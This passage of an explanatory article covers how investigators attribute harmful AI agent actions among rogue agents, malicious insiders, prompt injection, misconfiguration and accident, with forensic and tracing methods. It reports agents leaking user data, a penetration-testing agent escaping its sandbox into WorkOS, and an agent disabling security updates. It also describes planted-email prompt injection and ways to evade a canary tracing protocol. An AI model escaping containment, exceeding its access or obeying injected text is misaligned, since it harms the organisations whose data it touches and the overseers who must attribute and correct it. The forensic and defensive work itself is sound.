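# Rogue Agent, Malicious Employee, Misconfiguration or Accident: Attributing Harmful AI Agent Actions in Security Investigations

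## What has to be told apart when an AI agent does harm?

In computer security, attribution means establishing who or what carried out a harmful act and how it came about. Investigators have long done this for employees who misuse their access and intruders who steal it, and they now have to consider AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, usually on behalf of a person (the user) and with that person's access rights. When an agent leaks data, deletes records or breaks into a system, the log often records the user's name. The same entries can fit a disloyal employee, an agent that acted on its own, an outside attacker, a wrong setting or a mistake.

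Suppose a company's monitoring software raises an alert that 4,000 customer records have gone to an address outside the company. The log shows a database query, an export and an email, all under a sales employee's login. The employee's AI assistant uses the same login. The employee remembers asking the assistant to send a business partner "the figures they need", but remembers nothing about customer records.

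### How an agent comes to act under an employee's name

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Some of that text takes the form of tool calls, which are requests to run a command, read a file, send a message or use another service. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), which examines the open-source assistant OpenClaw, describes the loop around the model. Software gives the model the user's message and stored memory, the model selects the next step, and the software carries out the tool call and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. In the sales example, the assistant might search the inbox for the partner's last message, query the customer database, write the result to a file and attach the file to an email. The employee typed only one sentence and may not have seen any of these four tool calls.

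Each of those calls needs permission from the system it reaches, and the agent commonly uses the employee's permissions, which is called delegated access. A sponsored post for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes agents that hold the same permissions as the employee and can act without approval. It warns of an "attribution gap" where agents have no identities of their own.

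An attacker can exploit an agent's trusted access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems. The attacker modifies contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed every step. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. Gruber and Hilgert therefore see the central forensic question as what the agent did "versus what the user requested, knew, or intended".

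### Five explanations for one alert

The employee may have ordered the export, using the agent as an instrument. If the employee knew that the disclosure was forbidden, they are a malicious insider, meaning an employee or contractor who deliberately misuses authorised access. A malicious order can look like a routine request. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

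The agent may also have sent the records unasked. In the strict sense, a rogue agent takes a harmful action that no faulty setting explains and that nobody told it to take, whether its user, an outsider or its deployer (the organisation or person that configures the agent and puts it to work). OpenAI may have had such a case. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026), the company said that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and accessed US government websites, and its internal investigation was still uncovering further unauthorised activity. Unauthorised conduct is not necessarily rogue, though, because a bad setting or a loosely worded task could still explain it. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "rogue" more widely, applying it to agents that an attacker has compromised, so two investigators can both report a rogue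 agent and still disagree about whether there was an attacker.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the user's request and the contents of an email both reach the model as text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers put malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The partner's message in the sales example could contain such an instruction. An outsider could also have stolen the employee's password and exported the records directly, without involving the assistant.

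A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, permission or default that makes a harmful action possible or likely. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The sales assistant might have had an outside address on the distribution list of an automatic report, which would explain the leak by itself. Or it might have had access to the whole customer table when it needed only one account. That access would have made the leak possible, but the export would still need another explanation.

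Finally, the harm may be an accident caused by an ambiguous request, a tool fault or an honest error. In a request, "the figures they need" could mean a sales total or the full table. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes such cases in its list of root causes as a null hypothesis, under which a model that functions faithfully can produce a harmful output with no attack. Including this hypothesis helps investigators avoid treating every incident as hostile.

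A rogue agent and an accident are probably the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases nobody asked for the harm. The difference is whether the agent acted to bring about some effect outside its task, or caused the harm through a misreading or a broken tool while trying to do what the user asked. The outcome seldom shows which happened. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories and exposed customer records. A careless request, a bad default or an agent's own choice of where to store its work could each put an image in a public repository.

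### Causes that combine

More than one of the five explanations can apply to the same incident. In October 2026, customer records were retrieved in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells infrastructure to software developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed unauthorised access to October 25 and the bulk retrieval to October 30, when staff noticed an unusual volume of queries and closed public access to the tool. A week later, WorkOS reported that a security researcher had come forward to say that an agent built on ARTEX, a framework for automated penetration testing, had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached WorkOS by itself. WorkOS also listed four security gaps of its own that had let the agent in.

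An agent left its assigned bounds, a test environment failed to contain it, and the target had weaknesses. "Rogue agent" and "misconfiguration" each describe part of this. The account of the escape depends on what the researcher told WorkOS, and someone who had deliberately aimed the agent at the company would have reason to tell the same story.

Ezell and colleagues built their framework for cases of this kind. Following methods from aviation safety, they treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training or the code around the model, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as a malicious web page or excessive tool access, trigger the failure. Cognitive errors in how the agent understands or decides are the causes closest to the harm. For a prompt injection that sends private data to a third party, they name both poor filtering of the agent's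 inputs and the web page containing the hostile text. Each can be necessary for the harm to occur. In the sales example, a planted instruction in the partner's email would have achieved little if the assistant could read only one customer account. An investigator who stopped at the first cause that seemed sufficient would leave the other one unfixed.

### Who did it, what caused it, and did anyone mean it?

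Much confusion in these cases comes from treating three questions as one: who or what performed the act, what caused it, and whether anyone intended it. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. In the firewall log case, the agent deleted the logs and the employee intended it to. In a prompt injection, the agent also performs the act, but the person who intended it is an outsider who may not appear in the logs. An employee who pastes records into the wrong email discloses them without anyone intending it.

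Even the question of who performed the act can have several parts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) concerns agents that attack other organisations' systems. The victim of such an attack sees source accounts and network traffic, but nothing that identifies the account behind the agent or the company that supplied the model. Other parties hold those records. Finding the operator also does not establish intent, because the operator may have deployed the agent without meaning any harm.

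Investigators need a definition of intention that applies to both people and programs. An action is intentional if the actor chose it because of an effect the actor expected, and would not have chosen it without that expectation. Philosophers and computer scientists have more exact formal definitions, but this one is already useful. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent whose task is to maximise a system's uptime and which disables security updates to avoid reboots. The agent chose to disable the updates because it expected this to prevent reboots. If the updates had required no reboots, it would presumably have left them on. The weaker security is a side effect, even if the agent's output mentioned the risk beforehand, because the agent would have made the same choice had it expected no loss of security. The agent therefore disabled the updates intentionally but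 did not intentionally expose the system.

Applying the definition to an AI agent assumes that the agent's choice depends on a prediction of the action's effects, not that the agent is conscious or has feelings. An investigator can look for that dependence in the agent's behaviour. Purposeful language is poor evidence of it because, according to the ISACA post, models can convincingly mirror intent without any awareness.

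Analysts at Forrester, a research firm, use the word "intent" differently. They warn that "a prompt is not intent" and separate what the maker designed the agent to do, why the organisation deployed it, what a given role may request, what the user wants and which path the agent selected. This is a helpful checklist, since the sales employee's purpose and the agent's path may well have diverged. But Forrester defines agentic intent as the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints and the path the agent takes. That measures how far the agent strayed from its task, and an agent can stray far simply by misreading the task.

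### The older distinction between malicious and unintentional insiders

Much of the vocabulary that security departments already use for harm by insiders comes from the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insiders since 2001. The seventh edition of the centre's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines insider threat as the potential that a person with past or present authorised access will use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. It defines a malicious insider as one "who has intent to harm".

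The Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) defines an unintentional insider threat by four conditions. The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner; has or had authorised access; acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent; and unwittingly causes harm or substantially raises the probability of serious harm later. According to a footnote, knowingly breaking a rule is not in itself malicious. For example, a guard who skips a badge check and lets in an arsonist did not intend the fire.

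CERT's definition of a malicious insider has changed. An earlier version, quoted in SANS's *Decoding Insider Threat*, covers anyone who "intentionally exceeded or misused" authorised access and thereby damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information. Under that definition, an employee who knowingly copies customer records to a private account to work at home, and then loses them, is a malicious insider. The 2021 definition requires intent to harm, so it excludes this employee. An investigator in the sales case would have to determine which definition the company's policy follows before calling the employee malicious.

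The hijacked agent has a fairly close counterpart in this scheme, the employee who falls for a phishing email, because a prompt injection tricks an agent in roughly the same way. Of the 110 unintentional cases that the Software Engineering Institute had collected by 2014, 44 involved phishing or other social engineering, in which an outsider tricks an employee and gets in through malicious software or the employee's credentials.

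In other respects, the guide by Gardner and colleagues fits AI agents poorly. It defines a workforce member as "a human person", and an agent is not an employee, contractor or partner. The word "unwittingly" presupposes an actor that could have been aware of the harm. The evidence is also about people, since the repository behind the guide holds more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. It is doubtful that warning signs from such cases, such as stress at work, carry over to software.

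In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They hold that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". This change brings agents under the same rules for access and monitoring as people, but it helps less with attribution. An employee and an agent may share one login, in which case the investigator has to work out which of them took each recorded action.

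The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide covers AI as a means of deceiving employees but does not cover AI agents as insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that AI agents now belong in that category. He added that when the credentials are legitimate, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

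### Why the answer matters

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a remedy for the wrong cause can leave the real one untouched.

| Explanation | Remedy that fits | Likely result of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered it | Disciplinary or legal action, removal of access | The company blames the software and the employee keeps the access |
| The agent did it unasked | Retraining or withdrawing the model, approval for risky actions | An innocent employee takes the blame and the agent can repeat the act |
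| An outsider hijacked the agent or the login | Blocking the attacker, deleting the planted text, changing passwords | The planted text or stolen password still works |
| A misconfiguration caused it | Correcting the setting wherever it occurs | Other agents with the same setting stay exposed |
| It was an accident | Clearer requests, a repaired tool, a confirmation step | The company hunts for an attacker and the fault recurs |

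An investigation can wrongly blame the user or the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that incident responders may blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrusted data from a tool. In tests reported in *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), an automated attribution method blamed the model for all 64 failures that tampered memory had caused. That diagnosis leads a company to retrain the model and leave the tampered memory in place.

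Who handles the case also depends on the remedy. Forrester's analysts say security leaders may now have to choose between starting an incident response and filing a ticket to correct an agent's behaviour. In the sales example, suspending the employee's login would stop further exports through it whichever of the five explanations is correct, so the company should do that without waiting for a diagnosis. But if the partner's email contains a planted instruction, that instruction will still be in the inbox when the company restores the login.

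## Was a person or an agent at the controls?

After the login in the sales example is suspended, the investigator wants to know whether the employee or the assistant exported the 4,000 records. The database log can't show which, because like most logs it records only the credential sent with each request, and any person or program that has the credential can use it.

An agent can use an employee's credential in several ways. The employee may give it a token, a string of characters that a service issues after login and accepts in place of the password. The agent may work inside the employee's browser, where the employee is already logged in. Or it may run commands in a shell, the text interface to the operating system, under the employee's account. In each case, the service receives the same credential it would have received from the employee.

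*Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sharing credentials with agents as already common. It warns that agents running under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action so that they can't credibly deny it. A guilty employee can then blame the agent, and an innocent one can't easily show that the agent did it.

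### The same export under three kinds of login

How much the database can record depends on how the company set up the assistant's access. The three invented log lines below all show the same export.

Under a shared login, the assistant presents the employee's own password, token or browser session. The database checks it, finds it valid and writes:

```
14:03:22 user=sales.employee action=export table=customers rows=4000
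```

A delegated token names both parties. It relies on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. The employee logs in and receives a token. The assistant proves its own identity with a separate token and sends both to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The server checks that this assistant may act for this employee, then issues a new token with the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The database reads the new token and writes:

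```
14:03:22 sub=sales.employee act=sales-assistant action=export table=customers rows=4000
```

This works only if the database stores the actor field and the company uses the exchange for delegation. The standard behind the exchange, *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, also covers impersonation, in which the new token has no actor field. Token Protocol Explorer, a site that explains these protocols, describes such a token as indistinguishable from one the user obtained personally. In the site's example, the requester still has to present its own token to the authorisation server, so the server could hold a record that the database lacks.

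With a separate agent identity, the assistant has an account, keys and permissions of its own:

```
14:03:22 user=sales-assistant task=8841 action=export table=customers rows=4000
```

The line is clearly not the employee's login, but it doesn't show whom the assistant was working for. If forty salespeople share the assistant, the investigator has to find task 8841 in another record to learn which one it was working for. NIST's post therefore recommends giving each agent its own identifier, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners also recommend a distinct identity for every agent.

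Even the two better arrangements identify only the credential, not who or what used it. NIST notes that companies often leave agents' keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An employee who found the assistant's key there could run the export under the assistant's name. Some newer tokens work only if the sender also proves possession of a matching secret key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. But an employee with full control of the agent's computer may be able to get both the token and the key.

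### Standards still in draft

Companies that want to log both the person's name and the agent's have no agreed format. In March 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) stated that "there is no single, interoperable way to express" that one party authorised a request and another is carrying it out. The proposals to fix this are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless someone updates them.

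*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed that the user explicitly consent to a particular agent and that the token record the path from user to agent. Its last revision (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) expired on 26 February 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft with an expiry date of 1 November, returned to the actor field. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that pass work to other agents. The existing standard lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the list at each handover. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a July draft, combines such chains with evidence of the user's consent, which would be especially useful to an investigator.

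NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can tell agent identities from human ones, link users to their agents and track where an agent's prompts and data came from. It leaves open how to bind an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. The project would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the victim of somebody else's agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November (Galluzzo, 2026), reported more than 600 formal responses to the paper and still described the demonstration as planned. The centre has since published a summary of the comments and takes feedback on a rolling basis, according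 to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. For now, an investigator can't assume that companies' logs record delegation, or that any two companies record it in the same way.

### Signs on the employee's computer

If the login was shared, the employee's computer may hold better evidence than the database does. Operating systems can record which program started each process. The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk monitoring, examines a desktop agent that simulates mouse clicks and keystrokes. The sign that the agent was running was a program called "operate" starting a Python process, and whatever happened between the start and end of that process was the agent's work. Otherwise the activity looked the same as a user's, and even the recorded parent process was the same. An investigator who checked only which program had opened the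 file manager would find nothing odd, and would also need a list of the other processes running at the time.

Process records can mislead investigators about whether a person or an agent was responsible for a command. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. If the employee clicks "allow", the record shows the agent's program as the parent process, even though a person made the final decision. If the employee instead pastes the suggested command into their own terminal, the record shows only the employee's shell, even though the agent wrote the command. A click on "allow" is also weak evidence that the employee understood the command. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack on login systems in which the attacker sends notifications until the victim approves one blindly. It warns that agents can train users to click "allow" by reflex.

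Investigators can also check keyboard and mouse events. Typing a command produces keystrokes, while an agent that calls the database directly produces none. Windows also flags keystrokes injected by software, which can reveal the kind of agent DTEX examined. But ordinary scripts and accessibility tools inject keystrokes too, and an export that the employee scheduled the night before involves no typing when it runs. Missing or simulated input therefore points to software, but not necessarily to an AI agent. Real input doesn't rule out an agent either, since DTEX notes that the desktop agent it examined could be programmed to hand a step to the user, such as solving a Captcha.

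If the employee was typing a contract at 14:03 while their login exported customer records, someone or something else was probably using the login. It could have been the assistant, a scheduled script or a thief with the password. This overlap doesn't clear the employee, though. DTEX describes a malicious insider who has an agent find, collect and send out data while they carry on with normal work. A lack of overlap doesn't rule out an agent either, because the desktop agent takes over the mouse and keyboard and largely prevents the user from doing anything else until it finishes.

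Speed is similarly inconclusive. Twelve different queries in two seconds rule out a person typing them one by one, but a ten-line script could send them as easily as an agent. A slow sequence could also come from an agent that had to wait for an approval or for the model's next response.

### Can posting times separate people from agents?

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to use timing. It studies Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days of the launch, the agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. Li tested whether people were behind these posts, which was easily possible because anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name.

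Moltbook's agents run on the OpenClaw software, which wakes each agent at a set interval to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person telling it to post would make the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours give about 0.04, while gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours give about 1.2. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as influenced by a human.

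The data covered 14 days, 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts, but only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts could be classified. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. None of these accounts had clearly regular timing. The claims of consciousness, the religion and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with accounts that posted irregularly. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle band, with a value of 0.881. Li attributed that theme to people mainly because it was about one-seventh as common after the site went down and restarted.

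Li didn't know the true status of any account, so the method's error rate is unknown. The promotional wording of posts and the type of owner account showed almost no association with timing. Li interprets them as separate dimensions of human influence, but such a weak association also means that they don't confirm the classification.

That leaves the shutdown as the main check, and Li's account of it is inconsistent. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-run agents returned first. But Li reports elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The restart also reset every agent's login. If each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, an early return may show only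 that the owner was paying attention. Li acknowledges going from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

The measure can also misclassify an agent that runs on a fixed schedule but doesn't post every time. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and each time posts with probability *p*, depending on whether it finds anything worth answering. The gaps between its posts then have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − *p*), which is 0.71 if it posts on half of its wakings and 0.95 if it posts on one in ten. An agent that no human touches would therefore fall outside Li's autonomous category unless it posted on more than three-quarters of its wakings. The coefficient never exceeds 1.0 in this simple model, so the model can account for the middle group but not for the accounts that Li calls human-influenced.

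Interruptions and bursts of activity can raise the value. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a set of Moltbook agents scheduled to run every 20 minutes. When server limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of a 40-day period and found that 99 had irregular timing, with values well above 0.7. Yet these accounts were plainly automated. They worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, with median gaps under four minutes, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Irregular timing is clearly weak evidence of a person, even though these values are not directly comparable with Li's. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments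 as well as posts, while Li used only posts and dropped gaps of under a second.

Regular timing is evidence that a schedule triggered the posts, but it doesn't show who chose their content. An owner can rewrite an agent's instructions between scheduled runs, and the agent will then post the owner's message on time. Li acknowledges that an operator could also imitate this timing by scheduling prompts.

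Timing may be more useful for linking accounts to one another. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the study's initial period, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four with a script. Regular timing is elsewhere treated as a sign of autonomy, so this inference depends heavily on assumptions about how the accounts operate.

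Neither use of timing would settle the sales case. A single export has no intervals to measure. If the assistant had exported a report every Monday at 09:00 for months, an export on a Thursday afternoon would stand out, but either a new request from the employee or a planted instruction could explain it.

### Tracing an agent from the outside

An investigator can check for these signs only by examining the computer or the account. The victim of another organisation's agent usually can't examine either. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace such an agent to its owner when it relies on a vendor-hosted model.

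The evidence is split among three parties. The victim sees only the agent's outward actions. The model vendor has the text sent to and from the model, with the time, session and customer account for each call, but can't see what the agent did with the model's output. The account holder controls the agent's instructions, tools and software, and may have reason to hide them. In the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, the source became clear only when Hugging Face's investigation was linked with OpenAI's own inquiry.

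The protocol uses a canary to link the victim's evidence to the vendor's. A canary is a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass to its model. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, handles the request for the victim. Suppose an agent is sending fraudulent messages to a company's support desk. The authority has the desk reply with an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, and notes the time. It then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. The vendors search the inputs their models received in that window, and the one that finds the code can identify the session and the account. That vendor can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result on for legal process. The authority never sees unrelated customers' conversations.

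An agent that doesn't accept messages is harder to reach. The authority has to guess where the agent will go next, such as the next computer in a sequence it is scanning, and leave the canary there with a trigger that records when something reads it. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing.

A reference code fails if the account holder's software rewrites incoming text before the model receives it. For such cases the protocol uses semantic canaries, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood, the topic or the layout of a page. A single property, such as an angry caller, appears in many conversations, so the authority picks a secret combination and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of those properties.

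The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and an agent that solved hacking challenges in an isolated environment. When the account holder did nothing to evade detection, the search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation or a challenge server's response. The results for semantic canaries, with five planted properties of which the search required three or four, were more mixed:

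| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the adversary knows the full list of possible properties, though not which ones the authority chose, and alters each one it finds. This attack nearly defeated the method in conversations, where a property appears in few places. Planting nine properties raised the detection rate under this attack to 84.7%, and the rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages. Losing such details will presumably make a fraudster's agent less effective. An adversary can also discard any input that contains too many of the listed properties, but in the tests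 this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

If 10,000 conversations were under way during the time window, a false match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The vendor's answer is therefore a ranked list of candidates, and treating the top one as proven would sometimes mean accusing an uninvolved customer. The detector may also look somewhat more accurate than it is on web pages and hacking challenges, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more text to work with.

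The simplest way to evade the protocol is to run a model on one's own hardware, where no vendor has a log. The protocol also needs vendors to keep their records and cooperate, and the experiments did not test how a real vendor would respond. If an attacker used a stolen vendor account, the search would lead to the account's owner, who would be another victim. A match is good evidence that a model read the planted text, but a person who pasted that text into a chatbot would leave the same trace.

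### The agent typed it, but who wanted it?

Even a perfect log of who acted would not show why they acted. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked NIST for records with "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution". A delegated token supplies part of this by showing that the employee had authorised the assistant to act for them, though usually in broad terms and before anyone had thought of this export.

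Suppose the sales company had used delegated tokens, and its log listed the assistant as the actor at 14:03:22. The investigator could then rule out that the employee had run the query by hand. But the log entry would be the same whether the employee had ordered the export, a planted instruction had prompted it, or the assistant had misread the request.

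## What records does an agent leave, and how is an action traced back?

The assistant's own files may show why it exported the customer records, which the database log can't. The most useful is the session transcript, the stored sequence of user messages, model output, tool calls and tool results. Products differ in where they keep it and what else they store. Gruber and Hilgert documented these details for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, in what they describe as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

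### How the OpenClaw study located the evidence

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and copied the machine's entire disk before and after each action. The actions included installing the program, sending it text and voice messages, adding a calendar event and having it start a second agent. Software compared each pair of copies and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, the researchers opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. Because only one action separated each pair, they could tell which traces that action had left.

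The tests covered one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, Debian Linux. They left out working memory and network traffic, and didn't measure how long the traces survive. An investigator with a newer version may find the files elsewhere.

Most of the evidence is in a hidden folder named `.openclaw`. The study sorts it into five groups:

| Group | What it can show | Example in OpenClaw |
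|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the model arrived at a choice | "Thinking" blocks in `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` |
| Configuration | Which model, channels and permissions the agent had | `openclaw.json` |
| Memory | What the agent had stored from earlier conversations | `workspace/MEMORY.md` |
| Communication | Who contacted the agent, how, and with what attachments | `media/inbound/` |
| Actions | What the agent did, including scheduled tasks | `cron/runs/{jobId}.jsonl` |

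The session transcript belongs to several groups because it contains reasoning, messages and tool calls in a single file. The groups make a good checklist, but an empty group doesn't mean the agent did nothing. When Gruber and Hilgert applied them to an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, the reasoning and action groups were empty because the earlier researchers had not looked for reasoning traces and AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging.

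When someone deletes an OpenClaw session, the program only renames the transcript and adds the time of deletion, so an employee who tried to erase the conversation would leave both its contents and a record of the attempt. Runtime logs are much easier to lose, because OpenClaw removes those more than 24 hours old when it starts up. An investigator should therefore copy them before restarting the agent.

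### From the sent email back to its origin

Suppose the sales assistant ran on OpenClaw. These invented lines, much simplified, show the four tool calls in its transcript:

```
14:03:09  call=c39  tool=search_inbox    from=partner
14:03:21  call=c40  tool=query_database  table=customers
14:03:30  call=c41  tool=write_file      path=customers.csv
14:03:34  call=c42  tool=send_email      attachment=customers.csv
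```

The investigator starts with the harmful email and finds the call that sent it, c42. Each call's stored result repeats the call's identifier and includes an error flag showing whether the tool reported success. The investigator then uses the attachment's name to find c41, and matches the file's contents to the output of c40, the query that the database logged a second later. The transcript also contains the partner's message because it stores what the inbox search returned.

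Next the investigator reads the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote while working out what to do, or the provider's summary of it. The text just before c40 might mention a message, a stored memory or a scheduled task as the reason for the query. The employee may never have seen this text, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the part marked as the final answer. A plan in the transcript therefore isn't evidence that the employee knew about it.

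The investigator then looks for what started the run. If it was a message, the transcript contains its text and time. For messages sent through Telegram, OpenClaw also keeps the sender's name, handle and account number, which can show whether the request came from the employee's account or someone else's.

OpenClaw adds the contents of `MEMORY.md` to the model's input. If that file contains a statement that the partner receives the full customer table every quarter, investigators need to find out who or what wrote it. If the agent did, an earlier transcript should contain the tool call and the conversation that led to it. If investigators find no such call, a person may have edited the file directly, since OpenClaw's transcripts record only edits made with the agent's own tools.

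`cron/jobs.json` holds the instructions for each scheduled job, and a separate file records each run. No user message comes just before a scheduled export, but an employee might have set up the schedule months earlier, so the investigator has to find out who created the job.

The label "user" in a transcript can also mislead. An OpenClaw agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a temporary second agent with its own transcript. The parent agent's instructions appear in that transcript under the role "user", as a person's would. An investigator who opened only that file might see an order to email all customer records to the partner and conclude that the employee gave it. OpenClaw's session index may show which agent started the subagent, and the parent's transcript contains the call that started it, including the task text. The separate list of subagents is less reliable because OpenClaw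 clears its entries after about an hour by default.

Even a complete chain gives only the order of events. If the employee's request and the partner's email both came before the query, either could have prompted it. Some agents cite the inputs they relied on, but a citation is useful only if the investigator can tell which record it refers to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent made a payment and cited "in-3" as its basis. The log showed that the recipient's account number had appeared in a bill, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" referred to that bill.

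The researchers had language models trace such sources from the logs. In 28 cases, the source could be established only with the table. Without it, Anthropic's Sonnet still named a source in 26 of them. Twenty-two of those answers were correct, so a company that scored the model only on correct answers would have trusted it and missed the guessing. Supplying the table improved the results, but a citation still shows only which input the agent named, which may not be the one that influenced it.

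### Four grades of autonomy

After tracing an action as far as the files allow, Gruber and Hilgert assign it one of four grades: directly instructed by the user, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. If the employee had written "send the partner the full customer table", the export would be directly instructed. If the employee had written "send the partner the figures they need", the export would be interpreted from an ambiguous instruction. If the assistant had decided to share the table while doing an unrelated task, the export would be initiated by the agent. If the transcript were missing, the grade would probably be indeterminate.

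The grades describe how far the agent's action departed from the user's words, and they don't correspond neatly to the possible causes. An export prompted by hidden text in the partner's email fits none of the first three grades, because the instruction came from an outsider. Scheduled jobs are also hard to grade. Gruber and Hilgert treat runs without a preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but if the employee asked in January for a weekly export, the June export is still directly instructed. They call this part of the work interpretive, and they didn't test whether two examiners would give the same action the same grade.

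### What the files leave out

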